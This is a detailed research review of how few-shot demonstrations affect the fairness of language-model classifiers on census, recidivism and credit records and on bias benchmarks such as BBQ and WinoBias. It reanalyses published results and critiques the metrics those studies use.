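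Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.350 with no message, 0.436 with a neutral message and 0.401 with a biased one. The presence of a message raised the score by 0.086, and the biased content lowered it by 0.035. Without the neutral condition, researchers would have seen only the net increase of 0.051 and attributed it to the biased message. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the presence of a message lowered the score by 0.101, and the biased content raised it by 0.037.

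The census experiment in *DecodingTrust* happens to contain all three conditions, if one takes balanced demonstrations as the neutral ones and those with $b=1$ as the biased ones. The parity gap then splits like this:

| Model | Presence effect | Content effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −14 points | +9 points | −5 points |
| GPT-4 | −11 points | +18 points | +7 points |

Adding demonstrations by itself made both models fairer, but the link between sex and income made them less fair. These effects partly cancelled, so one model became slightly fairer overall and the other slightly less fair, depending on which effect was larger. For the same reason, two studies that compare only zero-shot and few-shot prompts can reach contradictory conclusions.

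For text, a rough version of this comparison is possible with OPT-6.7B, because Guo and colleagues also tested it with prompts that had equal numbers of men and women. Balancing the genders hardly changed the model's mean MaxTG (0.17, compared with 0.18 for random demonstrations), but it lowered the worst value from 0.47 to 0.33. Accidental gender imbalances may thus contribute more to the worst draws than to the average one, although a single worst value is too noisy to confirm this.

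## Why do studies of decisions from tabular records often find few-shot prompts fairer?

Zero-shot prompts tend to be much less fair on tabular records than on text, so demonstrations can improve fairness more. When a record states someone's sex or race, many models exaggerate the real differences between groups, and labelled records from the same dataset bring the predictions closer to the data. This also happened with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the census records in *DecodingTrust*, unless the demonstrations linked sex to income very strongly. But part of the improvement comes from treating the favoured group worse, and some classifiers that score as very fair are barely more accurate than random guessing.

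### From a table row to a prompt

Tabular data has one row per person and one column per attribute. Before a language model can classify a row, a program has to turn it into text, a step called serialization. For an invented person in the style of Adult, the 1994 US census dataset, the result might look like this:

```
Predict whether this person earns more than $50,000 a year.
Answer yes or no.

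age: 38
sex: female
education: bachelor's degree
occupation: sales
marital status: married
relationship: wife
hours per week: 40
Answer:
```

Other common tabular datasets work the same way. COMPAS describes criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. German Credit lists bank customers classified as good or bad credit risks.

The record above gives the woman's sex twice, because "wife" reveals it too. Biographies also reveal gender, but one that mentions treating children with asthma leaves little doubt about the occupation. A census row gives much weaker evidence of the answer. In the tests by Li and colleagues, conventional machine-learning models trained on thousands of records were right about 85% of the time on Adult and 65% on COMPAS. When the other columns leave the answer uncertain, a language model can rely more on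 stereotypes from its training text.

The wording of the record also affects fairness. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several formats. Strings of clauses such as "age is 38" and full sentences such as "A 38-year-old woman is applying for a loan" both tended to give higher F1 scores than the other formats but larger gaps between men and women, so a fairness result for one format may not hold for another.

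### Fifty examples for GPT-3.5

Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, had GPT-3.5 classify records from all three datasets, both with no demonstrations and with 50, drawing a new random set for each person. The next table compares how often the model gave the favourable label with how often that label was correct. The favourable label is a high income on Adult and "did not reoffend" on COMPAS.

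| Group | True share | Zero-shot | 50 demonstrations | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 13% | 6.5% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Adult, men | 30% | 46.4% | 33.9% | 26.9% |
| COMPAS, African Americans | 49% | 39.5% | 36.2% | 49.6% |
| COMPAS, everyone else | 61% | 81.7% | 61.4% | 76.7% |

The true shares follow from the other published figures. If $s$ is the share of a group that receives the favourable label and $R$ is the recall for that label, the true share is

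$$\pi = \frac{\text{accuracy} + s - 1}{2R - 1}$$

In the data, the share of people with a high income was 17 points higher among men than among women. Without demonstrations, GPT-3.5 predicted a high income for far too many men and too few women, so the difference in its predictions was 40 points. Demonstrations reduced this to 26 points, mostly by correcting the predictions for men.

On COMPAS, demonstrations narrowed the gap from 42 to 25 points without helping African American defendants. The model had been too harsh on them and became slightly harsher, while it stopped being too lenient towards other defendants. Recall, the share of non-reoffenders the model correctly identified, fell from 56% to 50% among African Americans and from 89% to 71% among other defendants. Accuracy also dropped by about two points in both groups, so the smaller gap does not reflect better predictions.

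On Adult, women did gain a little from demonstrations. The model found 43% of the high-earning women, up from 36%, while recall for men fell from 84% to 70%. The published rates suggest that the test set had only 42 high-earning women, so the gain would be three people. The change in the share of men predicted to have a high income is more reliable because it rests on a much larger sample.

On the German Credit dataset, GPT-3.5 hardly worked zero-shot. It labeled 98% of both men and women good risks, so it had almost no gap between them and an accuracy close to 50%. Demonstrations raised accuracy to about 61% without opening a gap. This is encouraging, but the test set seems to have had only about 100 people.

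### Removing the attribute and flipping the labels

Liu and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias. In one experiment they left out the column for sex or race. In another they gave every demonstration the wrong label. The table shows these results next to those of models trained on the full training data:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 39.9 / 48.3 | 42.3 / 33.4 | 0.4 / 2.8 |
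| Zero-shot, attribute removed | 28.7 / 27.3 | 23.9 / 15.7 | not reported |
| 50 demonstrations | 25.7 / 27.1 | 25.2 / 21.4 | 1.1 / 0.3 |
| 50 demonstrations, labels flipped | 14.8 / 3.7 | 2.8 / 7.7 | 5.7 / 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 19.0 / 13.7 | 19.3 / 14.8 | 8.7 / 14.1 |
| Random forest | 19.5 / 19.5 | 27.1 / 19.9 | 7.8 / 6.2 |
| Small neural network | 16.9 / 12.3 | 28.0 / 20.1 | 6.5 / 6.4 |

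(Each cell gives the demographic parity gap, then the gap in recall, in percentage points.)

Leaving the protected attribute out of the prompt narrowed the gaps about as much as adding 50 labelled records did. Since the rest of the prompt stayed the same, stating the attribute must have caused a large part of the zero-shot gap, though not all of it. On Adult, marital status and relationship can still indicate a person's sex. The COMPAS records include a risk category from the commercial COMPAS algorithm, which is notorious for its bias against African Americans.

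A neighbourhood can stand in for race in the same way. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave four open models real mortgage applications in two versions, one with a mostly minority census tract and one with a mostly white tract. One model showed almost no approval gap, but when it denied both versions, it gave more reasons, and different ones, for the minority version. Anti-bias instructions did not reliably reduce the disparities and sometimes widened them.

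Flipping the labels narrowed the gaps even more on Adult and COMPAS, which Liu and colleagues take as further evidence that the bias is inherent in the model. But accuracy fell too far for the smaller gaps to count as an achievement. On Adult, it fell to 68% for women and 61% for men. On COMPAS, it fell to 48% for African Americans and 41% for everyone else, which is worse than guessing. The model had partly learned the reversed rule from the false labels, and this conflicted with its original knowledge.

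The paper states that flipping the demonstrations' labels minimised the gaps on every dataset, but on German Credit it made both gaps larger. The labels clearly mattered here, whereas random labels reduced most models' accuracy only slightly in the text experiments by Min and colleagues. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 relied more on the examples because its training data contained few tables. The larger number of demonstrations may also have contributed, because large models learn more from the pairing of items and labels when they receive more examples.

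Few-shot GPT-3.5 remained less fair than the random forest and the neural network on Adult, but their conclusion that the same was true on COMPAS also needs correcting. On COMPAS, its parity gap was slightly smaller than those of the two conventional models, and its recall gap was only one or two points larger. The conventional models' advantage on COMPAS was that they found more of the people in both groups who would not reoffend.

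### Random examples with later models

Li and colleagues' study of prompt composition is a broader test because it also included zero-shot prompts and randomly drawn demonstrations. They tested GPT-4o-mini with 16 demonstrations and kept the natural mix of people in the test data. Besides Adult and COMPAS, they used a dataset of credit card customers who might default on a payment.

| Prediction and attribute | Parity gap | Recall gap | Accuracy |
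|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 26.2 → 14.5 | 17.9 → 7.9 | 76.8 → 77.5 |
| Income, race | 21.3 → 12.4 | 16.1 → 7.6 | 76.7 → 78.9 |
| Reoffending, sex | 23.6 → 21.3 | 14.9 → 19.6 | 64.2 → 59.1 |
| Reoffending, race | 60.8 → 39.3 | 77.8 → 52.4 | 64.3 → 63.0 |
| Default, sex | 8.7 → 1.6 | 19.4 → 2.8 | 77.9 → 64.4 |
| Default, age | 1.8 → 10.0 | 2.3 → 8.7 | 77.9 → 67.4 |

(Each cell gives the zero-shot result, then the result with random demonstrations.)

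With demonstrations, 13 of 18 gaps shrank, counting a third measure that averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. Even after the largest reduction, the classifier was still very unfair, with a 52-point recall gap between races when predicting reoffending.

The increase in the age gap is consistent with a zero-shot classifier that barely distinguishes between people. About 78% of the customers in this dataset do not default, so a model that predicts "no default" for everyone would be right about 78% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot accuracy was 77.9%, and its average recall over the two labels was 55.5%, compared with 50% for a constant answer. Demonstrations raised average recall to 65.3%. The gap between age groups grew as the model began to identify defaulters. This cannot fully explain the results, though, because the gap between the sexes shrank on the same dataset.

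Each figure is an average of only three runs, each with its own fixed set of demonstrations. The two default tasks use the same customers and labels, but their few-shot accuracies differ by three points, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of demonstrations affects the results.

Li and colleagues repeated the income task with four stronger models. These are the results for race:

| Model | Parity gap | Recall gap | Accuracy |
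|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14.9 → 13.0 | 16.5 → 13.9 | 82.4 → 81.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.3 → 14.1 | 21.9 → 18.9 | 83.4 → 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.5 → 12.2 | 33.6 → 9.6 | 74.6 → 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.3 → 12.5 | 9.8 → 11.7 | 77.7 → 84.2 |

Demonstrations most helped DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the lowest accuracy and the largest gaps without them. Qwen and GPT-5 gained two or three points of fairness and lost less than one point of accuracy. The models' parity gaps ranged from 15 to 31 points without demonstrations and from 12 to 14 with them. The conventional models, without any correction for bias, had a gap of 9.8 points on the same task. Demonstrations therefore seem to have pulled very different models towards the pattern in the data.

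Few-shot prompts were fairer on both balanced and natural test sets, so unrealistic test sets cannot explain their advantage. Earlier studies of language models on tables often used balanced sets, with equal numbers of each group and label, and Li and colleagues found that such sets usually make gaps look smaller. For GPT-4o-mini on income and sex, random demonstrations reduced the parity gap from 14.3 to 8.1 points on a balanced test set and from 25.8 to 15.2 on a natural one.

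Li and colleagues also report that conventional methods beat language models on both fairness and accuracy. Their main comparison averages results across eight bias-reduction methods on each side. A conventional model without any of these methods had smaller fairness gaps than GPT-4o-mini with random demonstrations in only 10 of the 18 comparisons, although it was more accurate on all six tasks. Anyone with a large labelled table still has good reason to train a conventional model on it.

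### A fairness rule and batches of twelve

A group fairness rule is hard to apply one person at a time, because a model given a single applicant has no information about how many others it has approved. The 2026 revision of *Few-Shot Fairness* tries to solve this problem. In the 2024 version, Chhikara and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini on only the Adult dataset. The two versions' results are not comparable because their designs differ.

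In the revision, Chhikara and colleagues tested mistral-small, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of applications to US law schools. Each prompt asked the model to classify 12 people at once, with three from every combination of group and true label, such as three high-earning women. The model classified the same 12 people five times, in a different order each time, and a majority vote decided each person's label. Most prompts also included one of four group fairness definitions, such as demographic parity or equalized odds, with an instruction to satisfy it.

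To choose the demonstrations, the program retrieved the most similar training record from the same group for each person in the batch. If one group then had a smaller share of positive labels, the program changed some of that group's negative labels to positive until the shares matched, starting with the records least similar to the people they were retrieved for. The few-shot prompts therefore showed equal shares of positive labels across groups, but some of those labels were false.

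When the prompt included a fairness definition, these demonstrations raised the average group fairness score from 0.585 to 0.613. The score rose in 27 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and definition, fell in six and stayed the same in three. More than half of the average gain came from demographic parity, the definition that the matched shares illustrate most directly. Its score rose from 0.569 to 0.636. The gain for equalized odds was less than 0.01.

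Without a fairness definition, demonstrations made little difference to the score, which went from 0.61 to 0.60 on Adult and from 0.46 to 0.49 on both COMPAS and the law school data. This comparison is a more direct test of whether examples alone help, and it shows at most a small benefit.

The score itself is a weak measure. It is the share of batches that stay within the limit of 0.2 on the difference in positive labels. With six people per group, this means that the numbers of positive labels may differ by one at most. If the model tossed a coin for each person, the probability of passing would be

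$$\Pr(|X-Y| \le 1) = \frac{\binom{12}{6} + 2\binom{12}{5}}{2^{12}} \approx 0.61$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the numbers of positive labels in the two groups. The average few-shot score of 0.613 is thus what coin tosses would achieve. The paper prints the formula without an absolute value, so a batch would pass however strongly the model favoured the second group. Coin tosses would then score 0.81, well above the reported averages. The authors probably meant the absolute difference, but neither reading makes the scores look good.

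Adding a group fairness definition to the prompt lowered accuracy in all 72 comparisons. Average accuracy fell from 67.8% to about 58% for zero-shot prompts and from 68.9% to about 59% for few-shot prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Fairness did not require this loss. Both groups in each batch had the same share of positive true labels, so a perfectly accurate classifier would have met the fairness definition every time.

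Mistral's results on Adult show that a model can score well on fairness while classifying poorly. It had the highest average fairness score of the three models, 0.786, but its accuracy was 55.7% and its F1 score was 27.7. The accuracy and F1 score are consistent with a model that predicts a high income for about 11% of people, although half of every batch had one. In a typical batch of 12, such a model predicts a high income for only one or two people, and any batch with fewer than two positive predictions automatically passes the fairness check.

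The revision shows that models respond to a fairness rule, and their individual fairness scores were close to perfect with both kinds of prompt. But its evidence that examples improve group fairness is much weaker than the count of 27 improvements out of 36 suggests.

### Models with no gap to close

Demonstrations can also make tabular decisions less fair, especially if the model ignored the record when it had no demonstrations. Azime and colleagues found many such cases among their ten models. In the default format, the base model LLaMA-3-8B had fairness gaps of exactly zero on all three loan datasets, as would any model that gave every applicant the same answer. Many of the other models also gave nearly uniform answers, and most did worse than a simple logistic regression.

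Adding two to eight demonstrations, with equal numbers of men and women, raised F1 scores by 5% to 60% relative to zero-shot prompts, but the effect on fairness varied. With eight demonstrations, recall gaps exceeded 10 points for some formats on the Ghanaian data, and fairness declined on the American data. Balancing the demonstrations by gender did not prevent this, perhaps because it does not balance the labels within each gender.

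In the small base models that Tenorio and colleagues tested, racial gaps similarly appeared on Adult once demonstrations raised accuracy above chance. On COMPAS, the same models gave everyone the same label even with demonstrations, so their gaps there can't be used to judge fairness. These results match those for the base models that failed on biographies. Whether a study finds few-shot prompts fairer thus depends partly on whether its models could use the records at all without examples.

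### Why tables and text give different answers

The choice of fairness measure explains at most part of the conflict between text and tabular studies. The main study of text used gaps in recall, while tabular studies often use demographic parity, but demonstrations made GPT-3.5 fairer on tabular data by both measures. Applying the 1-GAP formula to its results on Adult gives a score of 52 without demonstrations and 73 with 50 demonstrations. On COMPAS, the scores are about 55 and 77. The models that could classify biographies without demonstrations had an average 1-GAP of 88.6, so they started out much fairer and demonstrations had far less unfairness to correct.

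Part of the conflict comes from the high fairness scores of models that failed on the biographies. Stating the attribute explains more of it, since leaving it out greatly reduced GPT-3.5's zero-shot gaps. But this cannot be the only reason, because hateful posts also usually name the group they attack, and demonstrations widened the average gap on HateXplain. An explicit group label probably does the most harm when the other information leaves the answer uncertain and the model strongly associates the group with a particular answer.

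The improvement does not require carefully selected demonstrations either. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used random records, and most gaps still shrank. Some other studies, including *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* and *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (2024), chose demonstrations specifically to reduce gaps, so their results are limited evidence of what happens when someone simply adds a few records.

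Random records may help because they show how often each group really has the positive label. In fifty records from Adult, about ten of roughly 33 men and two of roughly 17 women are high earners, a much weaker link between sex and income than in GPT-3.5's own predictions. This would explain why models with very different starting points ended up with similar gaps. But in *DecodingTrust*, even a fairly strong link between sex and income in the demonstrations had almost no effect, so the group rates in the prompt may matter less than the other columns. Examples that show how education, occupation and working hours relate to income would give the model something better than sex to base its answer on.

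## Do examples reduce stereotyped answers in multiple-choice questions?

Examples can greatly reduce stereotyped answers, but mostly by getting the model to answer "unknown" more often. That answer is fair if a reader can't tell from the text which of two people is the secretary, but otherwise it is a mistake. Whether examples make a model fairer therefore depends on how well it still answers questions with a definite answer. The largest recent study measures this in a way that can hide such mistakes.

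### Tests with invented people

The best-known test is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Its roughly 58,000 questions come from 325 templates and cover nine kinds of bias, including age, race and disability. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) gives an example in which a board meeting starts late because a man and a woman have not arrived. The question is who the secretary was, and the options are the man, the woman and "not enough information". This version is ambiguous, so the right answer is "not enough information". The definite version adds a sentence saying which of the two was taking notes, and the model should name that person even if that goes against the stereotype.

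The opposite question about the same story asks who the board chair was. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) explains that asking both questions separates social bias from a model's general response tendencies. A model that names the woman both times gives one answer that fits the stereotype and one that contradicts it, so the two cancel out.

WinoBias, which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, tests how models interpret pronouns. Each of its 3,160 sentences mentions one occupation that mostly men hold, one that mostly women hold, and a male or female pronoun that refers to one of them. In half the sentences, grammar determines which one. For example, in "The mechanic thanked the nurse and gave her the keys", "her" can only be the nurse. In the other half, grammar allows both readings. Some researchers still count the more plausible reading as correct, while others treat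 "unknown" as the right answer. Either way, changing the pronoun's gender should not change which occupation the model picks.

These tests differ from classifying biographies or census records in two ways. First, both groups appear in every BBQ question, so the usual measure is how often the model's choices fit a stereotype rather than whether recall is equal. Second, the right response in half of BBQ is to refuse to choose, whereas a model that sorts biographies has to choose an occupation. A good score on BBQ therefore does not show that the same prompt would classify real men and women equally well.

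The usual bias score for ambiguous questions is

$$S = (1 - \text{Acc}) \times \left(2\,\frac{N_{\text{stereotyped}}}{N_{\text{named}}} - 1\right)$$

Acc is the share of "unknown" answers, $N_{\text{named}}$ is the number of answers that name a person, and $N_{\text{stereotyped}}$ is the number of those that fit the stereotype. The score is 1 if every answer is stereotyped and 0 if there is no lean either way. Suppose a model names someone in 80 of 100 ambiguous questions and follows the stereotype in 60 of those 80. Its score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If it names someone in only 20 and follows the stereotype in 15, the score drops to 0.10, although 75% of the answers that name someone are stereotyped in both cases.

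As with the biographies, a model that cannot do the task can look fair. OPT 13B was one of the twelve older models that Hida and colleagues tested. With four examples in the prompt, it did no better than random guessing on either kind of question, and its measured bias was almost exactly zero.

### What GPT-3 learned from different sets of examples

The most direct test of whether examples teach fairness or abstention is also one of the oldest. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, gave a version of GPT-3 eight BBQ examples and changed only which kinds of question and answer they contained:

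| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, definite | Bias score, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 43.2 | 3.7 |
| Balanced mix | 96.8 | 76.0 | 2.4 |
| Ambiguous only, all answered "unknown" | 99.9 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous only, all answers stereotyped | 2.6 | 97.3 | 24.7 |
| Ambiguous only, all answers against the stereotype | 2.5 | 97.0 | 23.6 |

(Bias scores are on a scale from −100 to 100.)

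When every example in the prompt had the answer "unknown", the model got a perfect bias score but answered only 13.2% of the definite questions correctly. The balanced prompt, which mixed ambiguous questions with definite ones, did much better. Accuracy rose on both kinds, so the model must have learned something about when to abstain. But it still seems to have abstained too often. It answered 97% of the definite questions correctly when none of its examples had the answer "unknown", so most of its errors under the balanced prompt were probably unnecessary abstentions.

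In the last two rows, the examples that followed stereotypes and the examples that went against them produced almost the same positive score. Both sets always named a person as the answer. GPT-3 seems to have learned from them to name someone, and its existing stereotypes seem to have determined whom. Si and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 picks up the biases in its examples, but if it had copied the direction of those biases, the examples that went against stereotypes would have produced a negative score.

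An instruction had a similar side effect. Si and colleagues kept the stereotyped examples but added a request before each question to treat people equally and to choose "unknown" when information was missing. Accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 2.6% to 96.6%, but accuracy on definite ones fell from 97.3% to 51.5% because the model chose "unknown" even when the information was given.

On WinoBias, the direction of the examples did matter. The team used 16 examples and counted one occupation as correct even in the ambiguous sentences. With a balanced set, accuracy on those sentences was 8.1 points higher when the right answer fitted the stereotype. With only stereotyped examples, the gap grew to 51.0 points. With only counter-stereotyped examples, accuracy was 30.0 points higher when the right answer went against the stereotype. This reversal came from a drop in accuracy on stereotyped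 sentences, from 89.2% with the balanced set to 50.8%, while accuracy on counter-stereotyped ones stayed at about 81%. The one-sided examples had created a spurious correlation between gender and the right answer.

Even the balanced set worked well only when its examples were in random order. Putting all the stereotyped examples last widened the gap to 13.2 points, and putting the counter-stereotyped ones last widened it to 21.0. Without a zero-shot run on WinoBias, these results can show which examples work better but not whether using examples is better than using none.

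### Small and mixed changes on WinoBias

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, made the missing comparison by measuring four instruction-tuned models in three ways. The baseline used no multiple-choice question and compared the model's probabilities for the two occupations as continuations of the text. The zero-shot prompt turned the sentence into a question with "Unknown" among the options. The few-shot prompt added three handwritten examples: one that fitted a stereotype, one that contradicted it, and an ambiguous one with the answer "Unknown".

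For each occupation $o$, the bias is the difference between how often the model picks it when the pronoun is male and when it is female. The overall score is the average size of these differences over all 40 occupations:

$$B_o = \Pr(o \mid \text{male pronoun}) - \Pr(o \mid \text{female pronoun}), \qquad B = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{o} |B_o|$$

| Model | Bias: untouched | Bias: zero-shot | Bias: few-shot | Accuracy: zero-shot → few-shot |
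|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87 | 27.79 | 25.72 | 94.93 → 96.88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 9.88 | 11.18 | 97.98 → 98.08 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 28.23 | 27.07 | 92.82 → 82.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06 | 27.79 | 29.15 | 94.93 → 92.58 |

(All figures are percentages. Accuracy covers only the unambiguous sentences.)

Asking a multiple-choice question changed the bias of both Llama models far more than adding examples to the question did. With examples, Llama 3 70B, the least biased model, became slightly more biased, and its accuracy barely changed. Llama 3 8B became slightly less biased and slightly more accurate. Falcon's lower bias score is not clearly an improvement, because its accuracy dropped by ten points and its bias on unambiguous sentences rose from 11.04 to 15.38.

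The Mistral comparison is unusable. All eight published figures in its zero-shot row match those of Llama 3 8B to two decimal places, almost certainly because someone copied a row by mistake. The Mistral row is probably the wrong one, since the Llama figures reappear in several other results for Llama 3 8B.

The remaining changes are between one and two points. They exceed the random variation between runs, but every run used the same three examples, so it is unknown how much the result would change with three others. Formatting alone can have a larger effect. Hida and colleagues tried nine formats that had the same meaning but differed in details such as the wording of the instruction or the case of the option letters. They measured the difference in Llama 2 13B's accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers on definite BBQ questions. Without examples, this difference varied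 by 34 points across formats, and with four examples it varied by 7.5 points. Examples narrowed this range for 10 of the 12 models. They may therefore make a bias measurement more stable even when they do not make the model less biased.

### A hundred examples and a correlation above 0.9

Sivakumar and colleagues then gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 examples. In one set every answer fitted the stereotype, and in another every answer contradicted it. A third, "neutral" set mixed both kinds with ambiguous sentences, in roughly equal parts. Only this set included examples where the answer was "Unknown".

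| Examples | Accuracy | Bias | Correlation with untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.93 | 27.79 | 0.98 |
| 20 neutral | 96.73 | 26.28 | 0.97 |
| 20 counter-stereotyped | 97.43 | 24.30 | 0.97 |
| 20 stereotyped | 97.87 | 27.08 | 0.97 |
| 100 neutral | 83.12 | 18.25 | 0.91 |
| 100 counter-stereotyped | 90.51 | 20.55 | 0.92 |
| 100 stereotyped | 96.93 | 30.64 | 0.97 |

A hundred neutral examples reduced bias by a third, but accuracy on unambiguous sentences also fell by almost 12 points, most likely because the model began to answer "Unknown" where the grammar was clear, which was scored as an error. Long prompts must also reduce accuracy in some other way, because it fell by more than four points with the counter-stereotyped examples, whose answer was never "Unknown". The published results do not list which wrong answers the model gave. The lowest bias, 15.13, came from 100 counter-stereotyped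 examples that featured the model's most biased occupations more often.

Sivakumar and colleagues base their main conclusion on the last column, which gives the correlation between the original model's 40 occupation biases and those of the prompted model. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher regardless of the number, balance and stereotype content of the examples. The researchers call this bias transfer and argue that developers should correct the model itself, because prompting does not remove its biases.

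A high correlation shows that the occupations the untouched model linked to men were, on the whole, still the ones it linked to men after 100 examples. But it doesn't measure how large the biases are. If a prompt halves the bias of every occupation, the correlation is exactly 1. In Llama 3 70B, the zero-shot prompt cut the average bias from 21.96 to 9.88, and the correlation was still 0.94.

It also says less about individual occupations than it seems to. Half of the 40 occupations are stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. Suppose that the biases average +30 points in the male half and −30 in the female half, with a standard deviation of 10 within each, and that a prompt completely reshuffles the order within each half. The correlation would still be about

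$$r = \frac{30^2}{30^2 + 10^2} = 0.90$$

A correlation of 0.90 may mean only that the model still associates carpenters with men and nurses with women. It can't show that the model's original bias causes its bias after prompting, and Sivakumar and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim. But when they opened the prompt with statements that reversed the stereotypes, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, the correlation fell to −0.47 and the average bias fell to 9.33. None of their sets of examples had nearly as large an effect.

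### When the prompt only hints at identity

The largest reported benefit of examples is in *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), a version of BBQ that doesn't name the groups. One prompt, for example, describes Person A as having smooth skin and Person B as having wrinkles, rather than calling them a young man and an old man, and asks which of them was uncomfortable using a phone to book a cab. The team collected 140 such cues and kept the 60 on which human annotators agreed. These cover age, gender, region, religion, wealth and caste (the hereditary ranking of social groups in South Asia). The caste questions come from *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version of BBQ.

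Vedula and colleagues tested eight open models, with 4 to 120 billion weights, and three closed ones. When ambiguous questions named the groups, the open models correctly answered "unknown" 87% of the time without examples. When cues replaced the names, this fell to 27%, and the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Adding five examples lowered the score to 0.06, a reduction of 79%. An earlier version of the paper, which used 64 cues and student annotators, reported a reduction of 84%. The closed models' bias scores started between 0.03 and 0.10 and ended close to zero.

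Caste bias remained highest, at 0.23. According to the paper, that is four times the level of any other dimension, but its list of other dimensions omits age. Age bias averaged 0.085 in the published scores for the eight open models, so caste bias was about 2.7 times as high. Part of the remaining caste bias may come from the cues. The only cue for Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, is that the person "is outcast", which is close to an explicit label and already describes mistreatment.

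### Fairer guesses or fewer guesses

The 79% reduction comes entirely from the models abstaining more often. With examples, the open models answered "unknown" to 89% of the ambiguous questions instead of 27%. If their remaining guesses had been as stereotyped as before, the bias score would have fallen to about 0.04, lower than the actual 0.06. Dividing the scores by the share of answers that named someone implies that about 71% of those answers fitted the stereotype without examples and nearly 80% did with them. The rise may reflect which questions the models still guessed on, since about 40% of the remaining guesses concerned caste, and 94% of those were stereotyped. But there is no sign that examples weakened the stereotypes themselves.

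Abstaining is still the right answer to these questions, so the improvement is real as long as the models do not also abstain when the text settles the matter. *ImplicitBBQ* cannot show this because its accuracy on definite questions leaves out every "unknown" answer:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{definite}} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{answers that name a person}}$$

Vedula and colleagues reason that an unnecessary "unknown" is a failure of reasoning, not a sign of bias, so their formula leaves those answers out. A model that answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 definite questions and gets nine of the other ten right therefore scores 90%. Hida and colleagues' formula counts "unknown" as wrong, so the same model scores 9%. If GPT-3 with its eight "unknown" examples had been right whenever it named someone, it would have scored 100% by the first formula instead of 13.2%.

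Vedula and colleagues say only that they picked the five examples by hand to represent the relevant dimensions. They do not report how many had the answer "unknown", which would help to settle the question. If all five did, the prompt would resemble the one that made GPT-3 nearly useless on definite questions, while a mixture of answers would make it resemble the one that worked.

The two prompts also differed in more than the examples. The zero-shot prompt instructed the model to answer "based on the provided background characteristics and context", which is close to asking it to treat wrinkles as evidence. The same instruction in the few-shot prompt mentioned only the context. Neither instruction states that "unknown" is an allowed answer, so the examples may have been the first indication that it was. According to the paper's text, the few-shot prompt also included a safety instruction,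 but the version printed in the appendix has none. That safety instruction, which asks for "Unknown" when information is missing, lowered the bias score from 0.31 to 0.13 without any examples. If the few-shot prompt did contain it, the examples account for only the further drop from 0.13 to 0.06.

There is some evidence that a few examples need not make a newer model too cautious. Sivakumar and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on definite questions from a smaller version of BBQ, and counted an answer as correct only if it named the right person:

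| Category | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 87.72 | 92.95 |
| Nationality | 91.35 | 95.22 |
| Physical appearance | 76.51 | 81.85 |
| Religion | 80.56 | 87.24 |
| Wealth and class | 94.00 | 97.28 |
| Sexual orientation | 92.07 | 95.04 |

Accuracy rose in all six categories. The three examples probably had the same mix as those for WinoBias, including one "Unknown". But this test had no ambiguous questions, so it cannot show whether the examples also made the model abstain when it should.

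## What happens when the zero-shot classifier is already accurate and fair?

Adding examples to the prompt usually lowers the fairness score of such a classifier, but a very high score has little room to rise and would often fall in a repeat test even without examples. Only a few of the published drops are too large to be due to chance. The clearest are for Flan-UL2 on the biographies and Claude Haiku 4.5 on law school admissions.

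### Six classifiers that started high

Aguirre and colleagues state that when a model's zero-shot accuracy and fairness are both high, demonstrations generally do not help and can even harm fairness. They do not define "high". With cutoffs of 60 for macro-F1 and 90 for 1-GAP, six of their 36 combinations of model and dataset qualify. Each has five few-shot results, one for each selection strategy:

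| Demonstrations | Flan-UL2, biographies | Llama 2 13B-chat, biographies | Llama 2 13B-chat, HateXplain | davinci-003, tweets | Flan-UL2, tweets | Llama 2 13B-chat, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 86.7 / 92.8 | 65.0 / 98.4 | 63.4 / 93.5 | 60.4 / 97.5 | 69.5 / 99.6 | 62.7 / 92.1 |
| Random | 84.2 / 84.6 | 84.7 / 93.2 | 59.9 / 71.1 | 69.3 / 93.9 | 69.7 / 99.1 | 60.9 / 97.3 |
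| Similar | 85.3 / 87.4 | 86.9 / 88.2 | 63.0 / 65.2 | 71.1 / 99.5 | 70.0 / 99.9 | 63.2 / 95.3 |
| Diverse | 85.4 / 83.0 | 83.7 / 94.2 | 59.3 / 49.2 | 69.9 / 86.1 | 69.6 / 98.8 | 62.2 / 97.2 |
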